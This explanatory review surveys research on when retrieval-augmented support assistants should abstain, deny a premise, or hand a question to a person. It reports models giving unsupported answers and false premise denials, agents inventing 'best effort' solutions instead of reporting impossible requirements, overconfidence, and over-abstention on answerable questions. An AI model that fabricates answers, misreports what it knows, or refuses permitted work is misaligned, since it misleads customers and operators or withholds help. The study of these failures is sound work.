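The passages supplied with an unanswerable test question should be on the same subject as the question, because random passages make the test too easy, as Yeh and Li's trivia experiment showed. Each DeclineCraft question therefore opens with a short scenario based on older wiki pages, which brings related passages into the search results. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, the average rate at which ten models correctly abstained rose from 50.9% to 57.4%. Testing an assistant on questions without scenarios could therefore make it look more careful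 than it is with customers, who often describe their situation first.

Someone also has to check that the questions labeled unanswerable really are. In DeclineCraft, a second model compared every candidate question with the older pages, and the researchers then reviewed all the unanswerable ones by hand. They also trained a simple classifier to separate answerable from unanswerable questions by phrasing alone. It scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so phrasing did little to distinguish them.

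DeclineCraft keeps three scores apart:

- Correct abstention is the share of unanswerable questions on which the reply admits that the model lacks the answer.
- The attempt rate is the share of answerable questions that the model tries to answer. A low rate means over-abstention.
- Accuracy is the average mark on the answerable questions, with half marks for partly correct answers and none for abstentions.

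Comparing models requires both the rate at which they correctly abstain and the share of answerable questions they attempt. With one round of retrieval, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly abstained on 87.7% of unanswerable questions and Gemma 4 31B on 83.3%, but Gemini attempted only 78.7% of the answerable questions, against Gemma's 95.7%. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 customer questions have no answer in the documents. At these rates, Gemini would mishandle about 12 of them and Gemma about 17, but Gemini would also decline about 192 of the 900 answerable questions, compared with about 39 for Gemma.

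### Copper horse armor

DeclineCraft's knowledge base contains 2,642 pages from the wiki for Minecraft, a computer game whose developers keep adding items. The pages are copies from 31 March 2025. DeclineCraft's 700 answerable questions come from those pages, and its 300 unanswerable ones come from pages that editors created after that date.

One unanswerable question comes from a player on a horse, who asks how many armor points copper horse armor would provide. The answer is four, but the wiki had no page on this armor until July 2025. The search returns pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Thakur and colleagues print three replies:

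- Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer and listed only the other four materials. This is a correct abstention.
- Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points. It then offered the figure for golden armor. This is a premise denial.
- Llama 3.3 70B, answering without retrieval, said 8 points. This is an unsupported answer. When it received the retrieved passages, the same model abstained.

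The researchers tested 27 models. They ran 13 of these both with and without thinking (reasoning that a model writes out before its reply), for a total of 40 configurations. Each configuration answered all 1,000 questions under three conditions: without retrieval, with one search that returned five passages, and with the option of up to two more rounds of searching.

| Average over 40 configurations | No retrieval | One round | Up to three rounds |
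|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: unsupported answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One round of retrieval significantly raised correct abstention in 38 configurations and significantly lowered it in none. The models still mishandled more than four in ten unanswerable questions. Correct abstention ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next 80B to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking.

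Some developers publish no training cut-off date, so their models may have seen the newer wiki pages in training. To check, the researchers had models answer the unanswerable questions without retrieval and scored the answers. The highest score, 19.8%, came from GPT-OSS 120B. Its training data ends before any of those pages existed, so it probably guessed from how older items work.

Using a larger model is not a reliable fix. Among the 20 open-weight models, larger ones answered more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.60), but size had no significant association with correct abstention (−0.24). Across all 27 models, release date had no significant association with correct abstention either (−0.16).

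The models tested range from Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, to Gemma 4, released in April 2026, and include Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Gemma 3, GLM-4.5-Air, Command A and OLMo 3. The closed models are all smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 3 Flash, and their developers have since released newer generations. The test included no Claude model. The results are most directly useful to operators who run open-weight models themselves, because they can keep using a model after its developer retires it.

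### Premise denial

A premise denial asserts, without evidence, that the thing asked about does not exist. Suppose the shop launches a trade-in scheme on Monday and nobody writes an article about it until Thursday. On Tuesday a customer asks how much an old kettle is worth under the scheme. Replying "We don't have a trade-in scheme" would be a premise denial, while "I can't find anything about a trade-in scheme" would be an abstention, which allows that the scheme may exist.

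A customer who has the launch email open will probably notice the mistake. Thakur and colleagues worry more about software agents that act on an assistant's replies, since an agent may have no information that contradicts the denial.

The model can correct a customer when the documents contradict them, as KB-104 does for someone who thinks they have 60 days to return a kettle. It can also deny a claim because something is missing from a list, if the list is complete and up to date, such as a list of the shop's branches. A general collection of support articles is rarely that complete or current.

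The way a test scores premise denials can change its conclusions. With one round of retrieval, Command A abstained correctly on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. If denials counted as correct, the figures would be nearly equal, at 72.0% and 73.9%. Newer models also score higher under that looser rule (a correlation of 0.47 with release date). So newer models seem to decline more of these questions, but partly by denying that the item exists.

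Thinking has a similar effect. Without retrieval, turning it on lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 percentage points across the 13 models where it was optional. The drop was significant for eight models, and no model improved significantly. Thakur and colleagues compared each model's replies to the same question with and without thinking. With thinking on, 372 abstentions became premise denials, while 51 replies changed in the other direction. Correct abstention did not drop overall under the looser rule, because the models still declined about as often.

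With one round of retrieval, thinking made almost no difference on average (−0.9 points) because the six Qwen3 models improved by an average of 11.6 points and the other seven got worse by the same average amount. An operator can't assume that thinking makes a model safer, and should run the test with it on and off.

The model Gemma 4 26B-A4B sorted the replies into abstentions, denials and answers. Its labels matched the majority label on 96% of the 70 replies that three people also labelled. The hardest cases were replies that gave the requested refusal and then denied that the item existed. An operator who searches the logs for a standard refusal sentence would count these as abstentions.

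A simple change to the prompt might prevent some of the denials. The prompt did not mention that the game might contain items newer than the wiki pages, and the researchers have not tested whether saying so would help. The shop's prompt could state the date of the last update and warn that newer offers may exist.

### When the model searches again

When DeclineCraft allowed repeated searching, the model judged whether its five passages were enough and, if not, wrote follow-up queries. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations and rose significantly in none, while average accuracy improved by less than a percentage point.

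One question was about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature the developers added after the cut-off. GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one search. After more searching, it found the page on Magma Cubes, treated the two creatures as the same, and described Magma Cubes instead.

More retrieved text may be part of the reason models answer when they should abstain. Across 11 models, the average rate of correct abstention was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten from a single search, and 44.9% with repeated searching. But repeated searching also changes the queries and adds a step in which the model judges whether the passages are sufficient before it answers, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

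Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, using 1,188 general questions. Half were unanswerable because they asked about the future, assumed something false (such as that tigers lay eggs) or left out something essential (such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the US state).

When researchers raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, the share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined to answer fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while the cost of each correct reply kept rising. The researchers call this over-searching. For most models, the most expensive replies were wrong attempts at unanswerable questions, because the models kept searching for answers that weren't there.

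The paper also reports that giving models a search tool reduced correct abstention by 12.8%, a relative fall from 54.7% to 47.7%. This slightly overstates the fall, because the results for the three kinds of question give a starting average of 54.1%. About two thirds of the fall from 54.1% comes from one very small model, Hermes3-3B. The other eight models lost about 2.5 percentage points on average, though Kimi-K2 gained slightly.

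The content of the retrieved documents mattered much more. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there wasn't one. Six models abstained on only 16 to 20% of unanswerable questions when every document seemed to support an answer, and on 89 to 99% when every document indicated there wasn't one. The two groups contained different questions, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. Only 13 to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer.

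This suggests that a shop should write down its known gaps. An article titled "Returning one item from a bundle" could state that there is no fixed rule and that the returns team decides each case, so that a search can retrieve it. But the benefit depends on how well the article ranks in the search results. When the researchers added artificial documents of this kind to their collection, correct abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%.

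Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on a final unanswerable question when the previous questions had all been answerable. After a run of unanswerable questions, its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly. An assistant may therefore be more likely to guess after a series of answerable questions, and a test that asks only single questions would miss this.

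The other models with search results were Qwen3-235B (with and without thinking), Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and o4-mini's deep research version. All date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have mostly moved on to newer models. The scoring may also be slightly generous. A person who checked 100 replies disagreed with the automatic judge on 16, and in 10 of those the judge had recorded an abstention where the person found none.

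### Rating whether the passages are sufficient

An operator can have a second model judge the passages instead of leaving that to the model that answers. Joren and colleagues built such a rater with Gemini 1.5 Pro. It receives the question and the passages, but no proposed answer. It first lists what someone would have to establish to answer the question, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic. It then works through the list and labels the passages sufficient or insufficient. On 115 difficult examples that people had labelled, the rater was right 93% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a smaller model, FLAMe.

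People had labelled the passages insufficient in 52 of those examples. Five models responded to them as follows:

| Model | Wrong answer | Abstained | Correct answer anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |

Each question is worth about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. All five models date from mid-2024 and are several generations older than those their developers now sell.

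On larger sets of public questions, the models answered correctly in 35 to 62% of cases where the passages were insufficient. They sometimes supplied the answer or a missing step from their training, or guessed correctly between two options. An operator who blocked every reply with insufficient passages would lose these correct answers, which would matter more for general knowledge questions than for questions about a private refund rule.

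Joren and colleagues wanted to keep as many of the correct answers as possible, so they combined the rater with the model's own confidence:

1. The model answers and estimates the probability that its answer is correct.
2. FLAMe labels the passages sufficient or insufficient.
3. A logistic regression, trained on questions with known answers, combines the two into a risk score.
4. The assistant abstains if the risk is above a limit that the operator chooses.

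In symbols,

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 p)}}$$

where $s$ is 1 if the passages are sufficient and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the model's estimate, and training sets the $\beta$ values. A stricter limit means fewer replies and fewer wrong ones. At the same number of replies, adding the sufficiency label typically raised the share that were correct by 2 to 10%, compared with using confidence alone. In one case, Gemma 2 on MuSiQue, the regression gave the label no weight and it made no difference.

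FLAMe can process only about 1,600 tokens at a time, so the method checks the passages in pieces and counts them as sufficient if any single piece is sufficient. It may therefore reject a question whose answer is split between two articles.

A newer test suggests that a sufficiency check can prevent many unsupported answers but also make a model decline many questions it could have answered correctly. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) tested the Sufficient Context method with GPT-5.1. On FaithEval questions, where the model should always have abstained, it did so 5.1% of the time under a plain prompt and 70.7% with the method. On MIRAGE, where most questions are answerable, the method made the model decline 49.6% of them, and accuracy fell from 91.3% to 44.7%. The researchers used default settings, so an operator who tuned the limit for abstaining on their own questions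 might get better results.

### Does retrieval make models more willing to abstain?

Thakur and colleagues found that retrieval greatly increased correct abstention, but Joren and colleagues report that it makes models abstain less. In Joren and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. The rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

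The figures differ partly because they cover different questions. Joren and colleagues' percentages cover all questions, in datasets where every question has an answer. Some of the fall in declined questions is therefore desirable, because models stop declining once they receive the answer. Gemini's figures seem to come from FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, where the passages were sufficient for 77.4% of questions. A model that declined every question with insufficient passages and no others would have declined 22.6%, close to Gemini's 18.6%, but the overall rate doesn't show whether Gemini declined those same questions.

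DeclineCraft's models also declined fewer answerable questions after retrieval, 2.7% compared with 9.4%. But the disagreement remains across all 1,000 questions, because the share of questions they declined still rose from about 12% to 19%.

The starting rates of declining to answer also differed. Without a search tool, Gemini had good reason to say it didn't know this month's facts, and it declined every such question, so its rate could only fall. DeclineCraft's models initially declined 17.1% of the unanswerable questions, which left plenty of room for an increase.

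The prompts may explain some of the rest. Joren and colleagues' main retrieval prompt asked for an accurate, concise answer ending with "The answer is:" and did not mention declining. DeclineCraft's prompt told the model to refuse when neither the passages nor its own knowledge contained the answer, and supplied the wording. The refusal began "The provided context does not contain the answer", which is easy to write when there are five passages to check.

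Joren and colleagues also gave a small model, Mistral 7B, the option to answer "I don't know", both with and without retrieval. With retrieval, its abstentions fell from 29.8% to 11.8% on MuSiQue but rose from 7.6% to 9.2% on another set, HotpotQA. So whether retrieval raises or lowers abstention can depend on the questions, even when the prompts are nearly the same.

Xie and colleagues counted unanswerable questions separately, as DeclineCraft does, and still found a small fall, perhaps because of the questions they used. A search for the capital of Georgia returns pages that name Atlanta or Tbilisi, and either looks like an answer. A search for copper horse armor returns a list of materials that doesn't include copper, which makes the gap easier to see. The grinder question is probably in between, because KB-104 states a refund rule that looks usable but covers only items bought individually.

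### Declining too often

An assistant can avoid unsupported answers by declining too much. Itai and colleagues measured both errors with 114 questions, in Japanese and in English translation. In 54, the passages contained the answer. In another 54, the researchers had removed the relevant documents. The remaining six had either contradictory passages or ones cut off partway. These are some of the English results:

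| Model | Correct abstention | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 93.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3% | 22.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the most reliable at declining unanswerable questions, but it also declined 20 of the 54 answerable ones. GPT-4.1 mini declined only one of the answerable questions. The two kinds of error don't always trade off, since Llama 3.1 8B was worse than GPT-5 both at declining unanswerable questions and at not declining answerable ones.

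Language made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 8 of the answerable questions in Japanese and 20 in English. All 15 models scored higher on correct abstention in English. An operator with customers in several languages should test in each language.

When retrieved passages contradict each other, the assistant should point out the conflict or decline to choose. For example, KB-104 might allow 30 days while an old FAQ page allows 60. Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction, while many models relied on one source without checking it against the others. But only three questions tested this, too few to estimate reliably how often models miss contradictions, so more testing is needed.

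Some over-abstention came from how the documents were prepared. When a program had split a large table into pieces and shuffled them, nearly all the models failed, often declining to answer even though all the data was there. Keeping tables whole, or at least in order, may reduce these refusals without changing the model.

The newest model in the study is GPT-5, released in August 2025. The others include o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-235B. Most of them now have successors.

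Several models scored very differently on this test and DeclineCraft. GPT-4.1 mini abstained correctly 86.7% of the time here, but only 33.0% on DeclineCraft with one round of retrieval. GPT-5 mini scored 91.7% and 70.3%. Itai and colleagues told models to answer from the passages and asked about invented companies, whereas DeclineCraft let models draw on their training data about a famous game and gave no credit for denying a question's premise. A published abstention rate is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will behave with a different prompt and knowledge base.

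An instruction to use only the passages can also make models decline questions that the passages answer. Thakur and colleagues tried the prompt from RefusalBench, a 2026 benchmark that alters questions and passages to test whether models decline when they should. With this prompt, six open-weight models declined 93 to 99% of unanswerable DeclineCraft questions, but also 33 to 78% of answerable ones. With DeclineCraft's own prompt, they declined 5 to 19% of the answerable ones.

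Many of those extra refusals were correct under the instruction. Each model received only the top passage from the search, and for 54% of the answerable questions this was not the passage the question came from. The shop needs a passages-only rule for refunds. Under that rule, the model should refuse a customer's simple question about a kettle whenever the search misses KB-104, so the way to reduce these refusals is to improve the search.

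## Deciding when to hand a question to a person

An assistant that correctly declines to answer the grinder question must still pass it to the returns team, because the customer wants a refund and only that team can settle the amount. For other questions, the assistant may need to do only one of these things, or neither.

| Customer's message | Do the documents answer it? | Does it need a person? |
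|---|---|---|
| "How long do I have to return an unopened kettle?" | Yes | No |
| "I was in hospital and missed the 30 days by a week. Can you make an exception?" | Yes, the limit is 30 days | Yes, someone who can waive the limit |
| "The kettle burned my daughter's hand. How do I send it back?" | Yes | Yes, because of the injury |
| "Which factory made the lid?" | No | Probably not |
| "Can I return the grinder and keep the coffee machine?" | No | Yes |

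An assistant that escalates only when it can't find an answer would quote the 30-day rule to the customer who was in hospital and close the conversation. The factory question doesn't need a person, and the reply "I can't find that in our product information" is enough.

Some questions need a person because only a person has the authority to decide them, and better documents would not change that. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording work that people and AI agents share, gives the example of an agent that proposes a discretionary credit to a customer. The credit exceeds a policy threshold, so the agent requests human review. The reviewer changes the amount, which takes it past another threshold and brings in a second reviewer. The policy requires people to make both decisions, however good the agent's draft is.

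Staff may also have information that the assistant lacks. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) checked 8,680 factual claims that support staff at T-Tech had made to customers. About a quarter lacked full support in the documents and records available to the company's assistant. Roughly half of those involved missing or incomplete customer records.

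A reply can mention a person without escalating. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into checks that a program can run, defines a reply as escalating if it transfers the customer to a live person, opens a ticket that a specialist will handle, tells the customer that a person will contact them, or links to an immediate live chat. Giving a phone number, an email address or a general support page doesn't count, because it leaves the customer to make contact. A promise that someone will email does count, so the operator should check that a ticket exists.

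### Comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of a handoff

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for how sure a model should be before it acts alone. Suppose a wrong answer costs $W$, escalating costs $E$, a correct answer costs nothing, and the model has a probability $p$ of being right. Answering then costs $(1-p)W$ on average, while escalating costs $E$ whatever the model would have said. Answering is worthwhile only if

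$$(1-p)W \le E$$

which rearranges to

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{E}{W}$$

Suppose an escalated question costs the shop $6 in staff time, and a wrong answer costs it $60 in corrections, goodwill payments and lost business. Escalating is then cheaper on average when the model's answer has less than a 90% chance of being right (1 − 6/60).

If a wrong answer costs $60 and the model gets 85% of questions of a certain kind right, answering one costs an average of 0.15 × $60 = $9. Escalating it costs $6, so the model should escalate. But if the model estimates its accuracy at 93%, it will calculate the cost of answering as 0.07 × $60 = $4.20 and answer anyway. Over 1,000 such questions, this overconfidence costs the shop $3,000 more than escalating would.

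If a model overestimates its chance of being right by eight percentage points, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold from 90% to 82%. Underestimating it by eight points raises the effective threshold to 98%, so the model would escalate questions that it gets right 95% of the time, at $6 each when answering would cost $3.

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of a handoff and the cost of a mistake. If a handoff still costs $6, the threshold is 50% when a mistake costs $12 and 99% when it costs $600. A shop therefore shouldn't use the same threshold for delivery times as for electrical safety. If the three defensible refunds in the grinder question were equally likely, a guess would have a one-in-three chance of being right, far below any sensible threshold, and would cost $40 on average.

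### Where the simple rule breaks down

The rule assumes that the person answers correctly. If staff make a $60 mistake on 5% of escalated questions, the average cost of escalating rises from $6 to $9 and the threshold falls to 85%.

It also assumes that somebody is available. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, replace the fixed cost of escalating with one that depends on the backlog, because each handoff can delay the questions behind it. The threshold becomes

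$$1 - \frac{M}{W}$$

where $M$ is the direct cost of the handoff plus the extra waiting it is likely to cause. If a busy afternoon adds $6 of delay to the usual $6, the threshold drops from 90% to 80%, and the model should answer the question that it has an 85% chance of getting right. In a simulation with medical exam questions, ignoring the queue did no harm when the experts cleared each question before the next one arrived. It became expensive when questions piled up.

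However, the assistant has no authority to waive a deadline even when the team has a backlog, so it should still pass the request from the customer who was in hospital to a person. It can record the request and tell the customer when someone is likely to reply.

The two-cost rule leaves out other options. If leaving the factory question unanswered costs the shop $1 in goodwill, replying "not covered" is cheaper than a $6 handoff. If the system needs only one missing detail to answer the question, asking the user for it may cost even less.

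Staff could estimate $p$ by marking a random sample of past answers on each subject. If 170 out of 200 are right, the estimate is 85%, give or take about five points, which is barely precise enough to distinguish it from a 90% threshold.

The sample must include questions that the assistant answered alone. In the system that Saketos and colleagues study, feedback on whether the model was right comes only from escalated questions. Once such a system starts answering a type of question unaided, it gets no more feedback on that type, so an overestimate of the model's accuracy may never be corrected. Their algorithm therefore starts by assuming the lowest plausible accuracy and escalates more questions until it has enough evidence.

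### The thresholds that models apply

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models decide whether to escalate, using records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether guests would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The study also used a set of moral dilemmas as an extra check.

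The main prompts included an accuracy signal, a sentence describing how well a simple statistical rule predicted similar cases. For example, it might say that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared cases with different accuracies to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
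|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right.

These prompts included no costs, so no threshold in the table is wrong in itself. But a shop that needs a 90% threshold would get too many unaided answers from GPT-5-mini and too many handoffs from Llama 3.3 70B. Choosing a larger model from the same family wouldn't reliably help. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than GPT-5-nano.

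The researchers then removed the accuracy signal and used each model's new escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). This measure is indirect, since a model might escalate more or less for reasons unrelated to confidence.

An operator who checks only how well a model estimates its own accuracy on average can also miss large errors on particular tasks. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate of its accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments.

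Telling a model the costs can help, especially if it also has room to reason. The researchers stated that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which sets the threshold at 75%. They then counted how often two models made the choice that the rule recommends:

| Prompt | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, minimal or no reasoning | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Costs stated | 75.8% | 63.9% |
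| More reasoning | 73.2% | 61.9% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 87.1% | 78.8% |

With reasoning alone, Qwen's predictions improved but it escalated less, so its choices were no better overall.

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, had a larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the prompt and calculate the expected cost of acting. It then made the right choice in essentially 100% of cases, including on film preferences, which were not in its training examples.

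Without the accuracy signal, the score fell to about 84%. It was only 48 to 68% at the four-to-one cost ratio, where the right choice depends on a fairly exact accuracy estimate. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually choosing one between 75 and 85%. Fine-tuning had taught it a calculation that a line of code could do, but not how to judge its own reliability.

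In these tasks, the models chose between two options, without retrieved documents or a customer to answer, and in most tests the prompt supplied an accuracy figure that a support assistant wouldn't have. The study is good evidence that models differ in how readily they escalate and that operators should test this before deployment. However, operators shouldn't apply its thresholds and percentages to a RAG assistant.

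### Stated confidence as a trigger

The easiest way to estimate $p$ is to ask the model, but retrieved passages can make its estimate misleading. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three passages per question and asked for an answer with a percentage confidence. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, known as the expected calibration error, was more than 40 percentage points.

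The researchers looked more closely at two of the models. Adding unhelpful passages to one that contained the answer made the models more confident. When the added passages contradicted the correct one, the models' confidence stayed about the same but became a worse guide to whether they were right. That would be a problem at the shop if the search returned both KB-104 and an old FAQ page with a different return window.

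Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training cut one measure of calibration error from 0.357 to 0.036, where 0 is perfect. Asking the model to assess its own answer only reduced the error to 0.340, while mathematically rescaling the confidence scores reduced it to between 0.166 and 0.185. The trained model still matched the expected answer on only 27.4% of questions, but better calibration helps an operator tell which answers to escalate.

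A confidence trigger also fails if the model doesn't recognise that a task is impossible. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial AI agents on 94 tasks from seven companies. A typical procurement task asked the agent to choose, from a catalogue of 2,000 components, the cheapest set that met a list of requirements. When conflicting requirements made this impossible, most responses gave an invented "best effort" solution instead of reporting the conflict.

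The paper gives no exact count, and these were purchasing tasks, not support questions. The request for a finished cost breakdown may also have encouraged the agents to produce one. The same thing could happen at the shop if a customer asked for a new coffee machine and grinder for under $200, but the cheapest way to buy both was the $240 bundle. A program can catch some of these failures by checking the proposed answer against every stated requirement.

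### Evidence, rules and conversation history

A sufficiency check, such as the rater that Joren and colleagues built, assesses the retrieved passages instead of relying on the model's rating of its own answer. It should flag the grinder question. But it would pass the request for an exception after a hospital stay, because KB-104 clearly states the limit, and it would flag the factory question, which doesn't need to go to a person.

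Fixed rules based on topic suit questions about authority and safety. The shop could send staff every message about an injury, a legal threat or a request for an exception, regardless of the model's confidence. Such rules are easy to audit, but the software still has to detect which messages they cover.

Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Customers in Distress*, describe how an assistant at the bank NatWest does this. The assistant asks customers about suspicious payments and sorts their cases into fraud, scams and disputes. A separate language model looks for signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to end the chat, then directs them elsewhere, for example to a specialist team's phone line. (Under *SCOPE*'s definition, giving the customer a phone number would not count as escalation.)

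The handoff model's precision (the share of its handoffs that were needed) and recall (the share of needed handoffs that it made) were both above 90%. The researchers measured both with a set of trigger phrases, but a real customer in distress may not say anything so recognisable.

Precision could also be much lower in live use, where few conversations need a handoff. Suppose half the messages in a test need one, and precision and recall are both 90%. The model then wrongly hands over 10% of the messages that don't need a handoff. If only 200 of 10,000 live conversations need one, the same error rates would produce 180 correct handoffs and 980 needless ones, a precision of about 16%. Atreya and colleagues don't report the mix of messages in their test, so readers can't use its precision to calculate the precision in live use.

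Frustration is harder to detect reliably than a request to end the chat. In one comparison, an automated judge and human experts agreed on 79 to 92% of ratings for qualities such as factual accuracy, but on only about 60% for empathy and frustration.

The history of a conversation can reveal problems that no single message shows. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAG assistant for a financial platform. The assistant's language model chooses between answering, asking a clarifying question and proposing a handoff. Ordinary code then decides whether a proposed handoff is appropriate. The code tracks clarifying questions and requests for a person, limits how often the assistant can ask for clarification, and resets its record when the customer changes the subject.

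This design stops an assistant from repeatedly asking which kettle the customer owns and from handing over every conversation that contains the word "manager". If the limits are too strict, customers may have to keep asking for a person.

Reviewers judged this assistant correct in 89.52% of 1,508 sessions, compared with 79.00% of 1,508 for the older RAG system. Customers reached the two systems through different entry points, and Wu and colleagues didn't assign customers at random, so the systems may have received different questions. The researchers also didn't measure the accuracy of handoffs separately.

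Here is how each trigger would probably respond to four cases at the shop:

| Case | Low stated confidence | Insufficient passages | Fixed topic rule | Conversation history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for one item from a bundle | Perhaps | Yes | Only if someone foresaw it | No |
| Exception after a hospital stay | No | No | Yes | No |
| Third failed attempt to explain a fault | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Yes |
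| Which factory made the lid | Perhaps | Yes, needlessly | No | No |

No single trigger covers all the cases that need a person. It makes sense to apply the fixed rules first, since they hold whatever the model's confidence. The software can then check the passages and compare the estimated accuracy with the threshold. The conversation counters can force a handoff at any point. The case must also reach the right team. LinkedIn's assistant routed cases correctly about two thirds of the time, even after improvements.

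### What happens when the handoff comes late

The timing of a handoff may affect how much it helps. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that handled standard support chats on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in August 2024. Staff supervised the agent and could take over whenever they chose. A monitoring program also called them in when the agent could not handle a question or a customer seemed frustrated.

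The researchers matched each chat with a similar one that a person had handled from the start. The table gives the differences from those matched chats:

| Reason for the handoff | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question beyond the agent | 4,879 | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Customer frustrated | 954 | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
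| Supervisor chose to step in | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No handoff | 3,874 | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Staff largely made up for the agent's technical limits, though this took extra time. They were much less successful with frustrated customers. The program tended to flag frustration late in the chat, and staff who took over at that stage replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Supervisors who stepped in on their own judgement usually did so earlier, and the results were better.

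Wang and colleagues plausibly conclude that early intervention matters, but their comparison can't establish it, because a customer who became angry with the agent may have had a harder problem than the matched customer in ways the matching could not capture.

The results still suggest that $E$, the cost of escalating, may rise during a conversation. If an assistant waits for clear signs of anger, the person who takes over may need more time and be less likely to fix the problem. Counting failed attempts might trigger the handoff sooner.

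The person taking over also needs to know what has happened. In the system that Wu and colleagues describe, staff receive the customer's question, the relevant conversation, the assistant's attempted reply and the evidence it had. This could save the customer from explaining the problem again, and it lets staff mark which evidence was wrong or missing.

### The costs of escalating too often

An assistant that passes every question to staff makes few mistakes of its own, but saves the staff no work. If the assistant would get 95% of 1,000 questions right, then with the shop's costs, escalating them all costs $6,000, while having the assistant answer them costs $3,000. Those handoffs also lengthen the wait for customers who need a person.

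The Taobao experiment suggests that relieving staff of routine chats can help other customers. Staff who supervised the AI agent also handled chats that were too unusual for it. Those chats were 1.8% shorter than the control group's, and customers rated them 0.09 points higher. These staff also switched away from such chats less often, according to activity logs. Needless handoffs would presumably reduce that benefit.

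An assistant can hand fewer conversations to people without making service worse. In an eight-day randomised test, T-Tech's assistant closed 80.8% of conversations without a person, compared with 63.3% for the company's older scripted bot. Staff time per customer fell by 30.4%, and the share of customers who made contact again within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Experts found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments from the new assistant.

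This comparison involved two different systems, so it doesn't show that an operator can safely make an existing assistant escalate less. Stoianov and colleagues also point out that a closed conversation may not have been resolved, since some customers may have given up.

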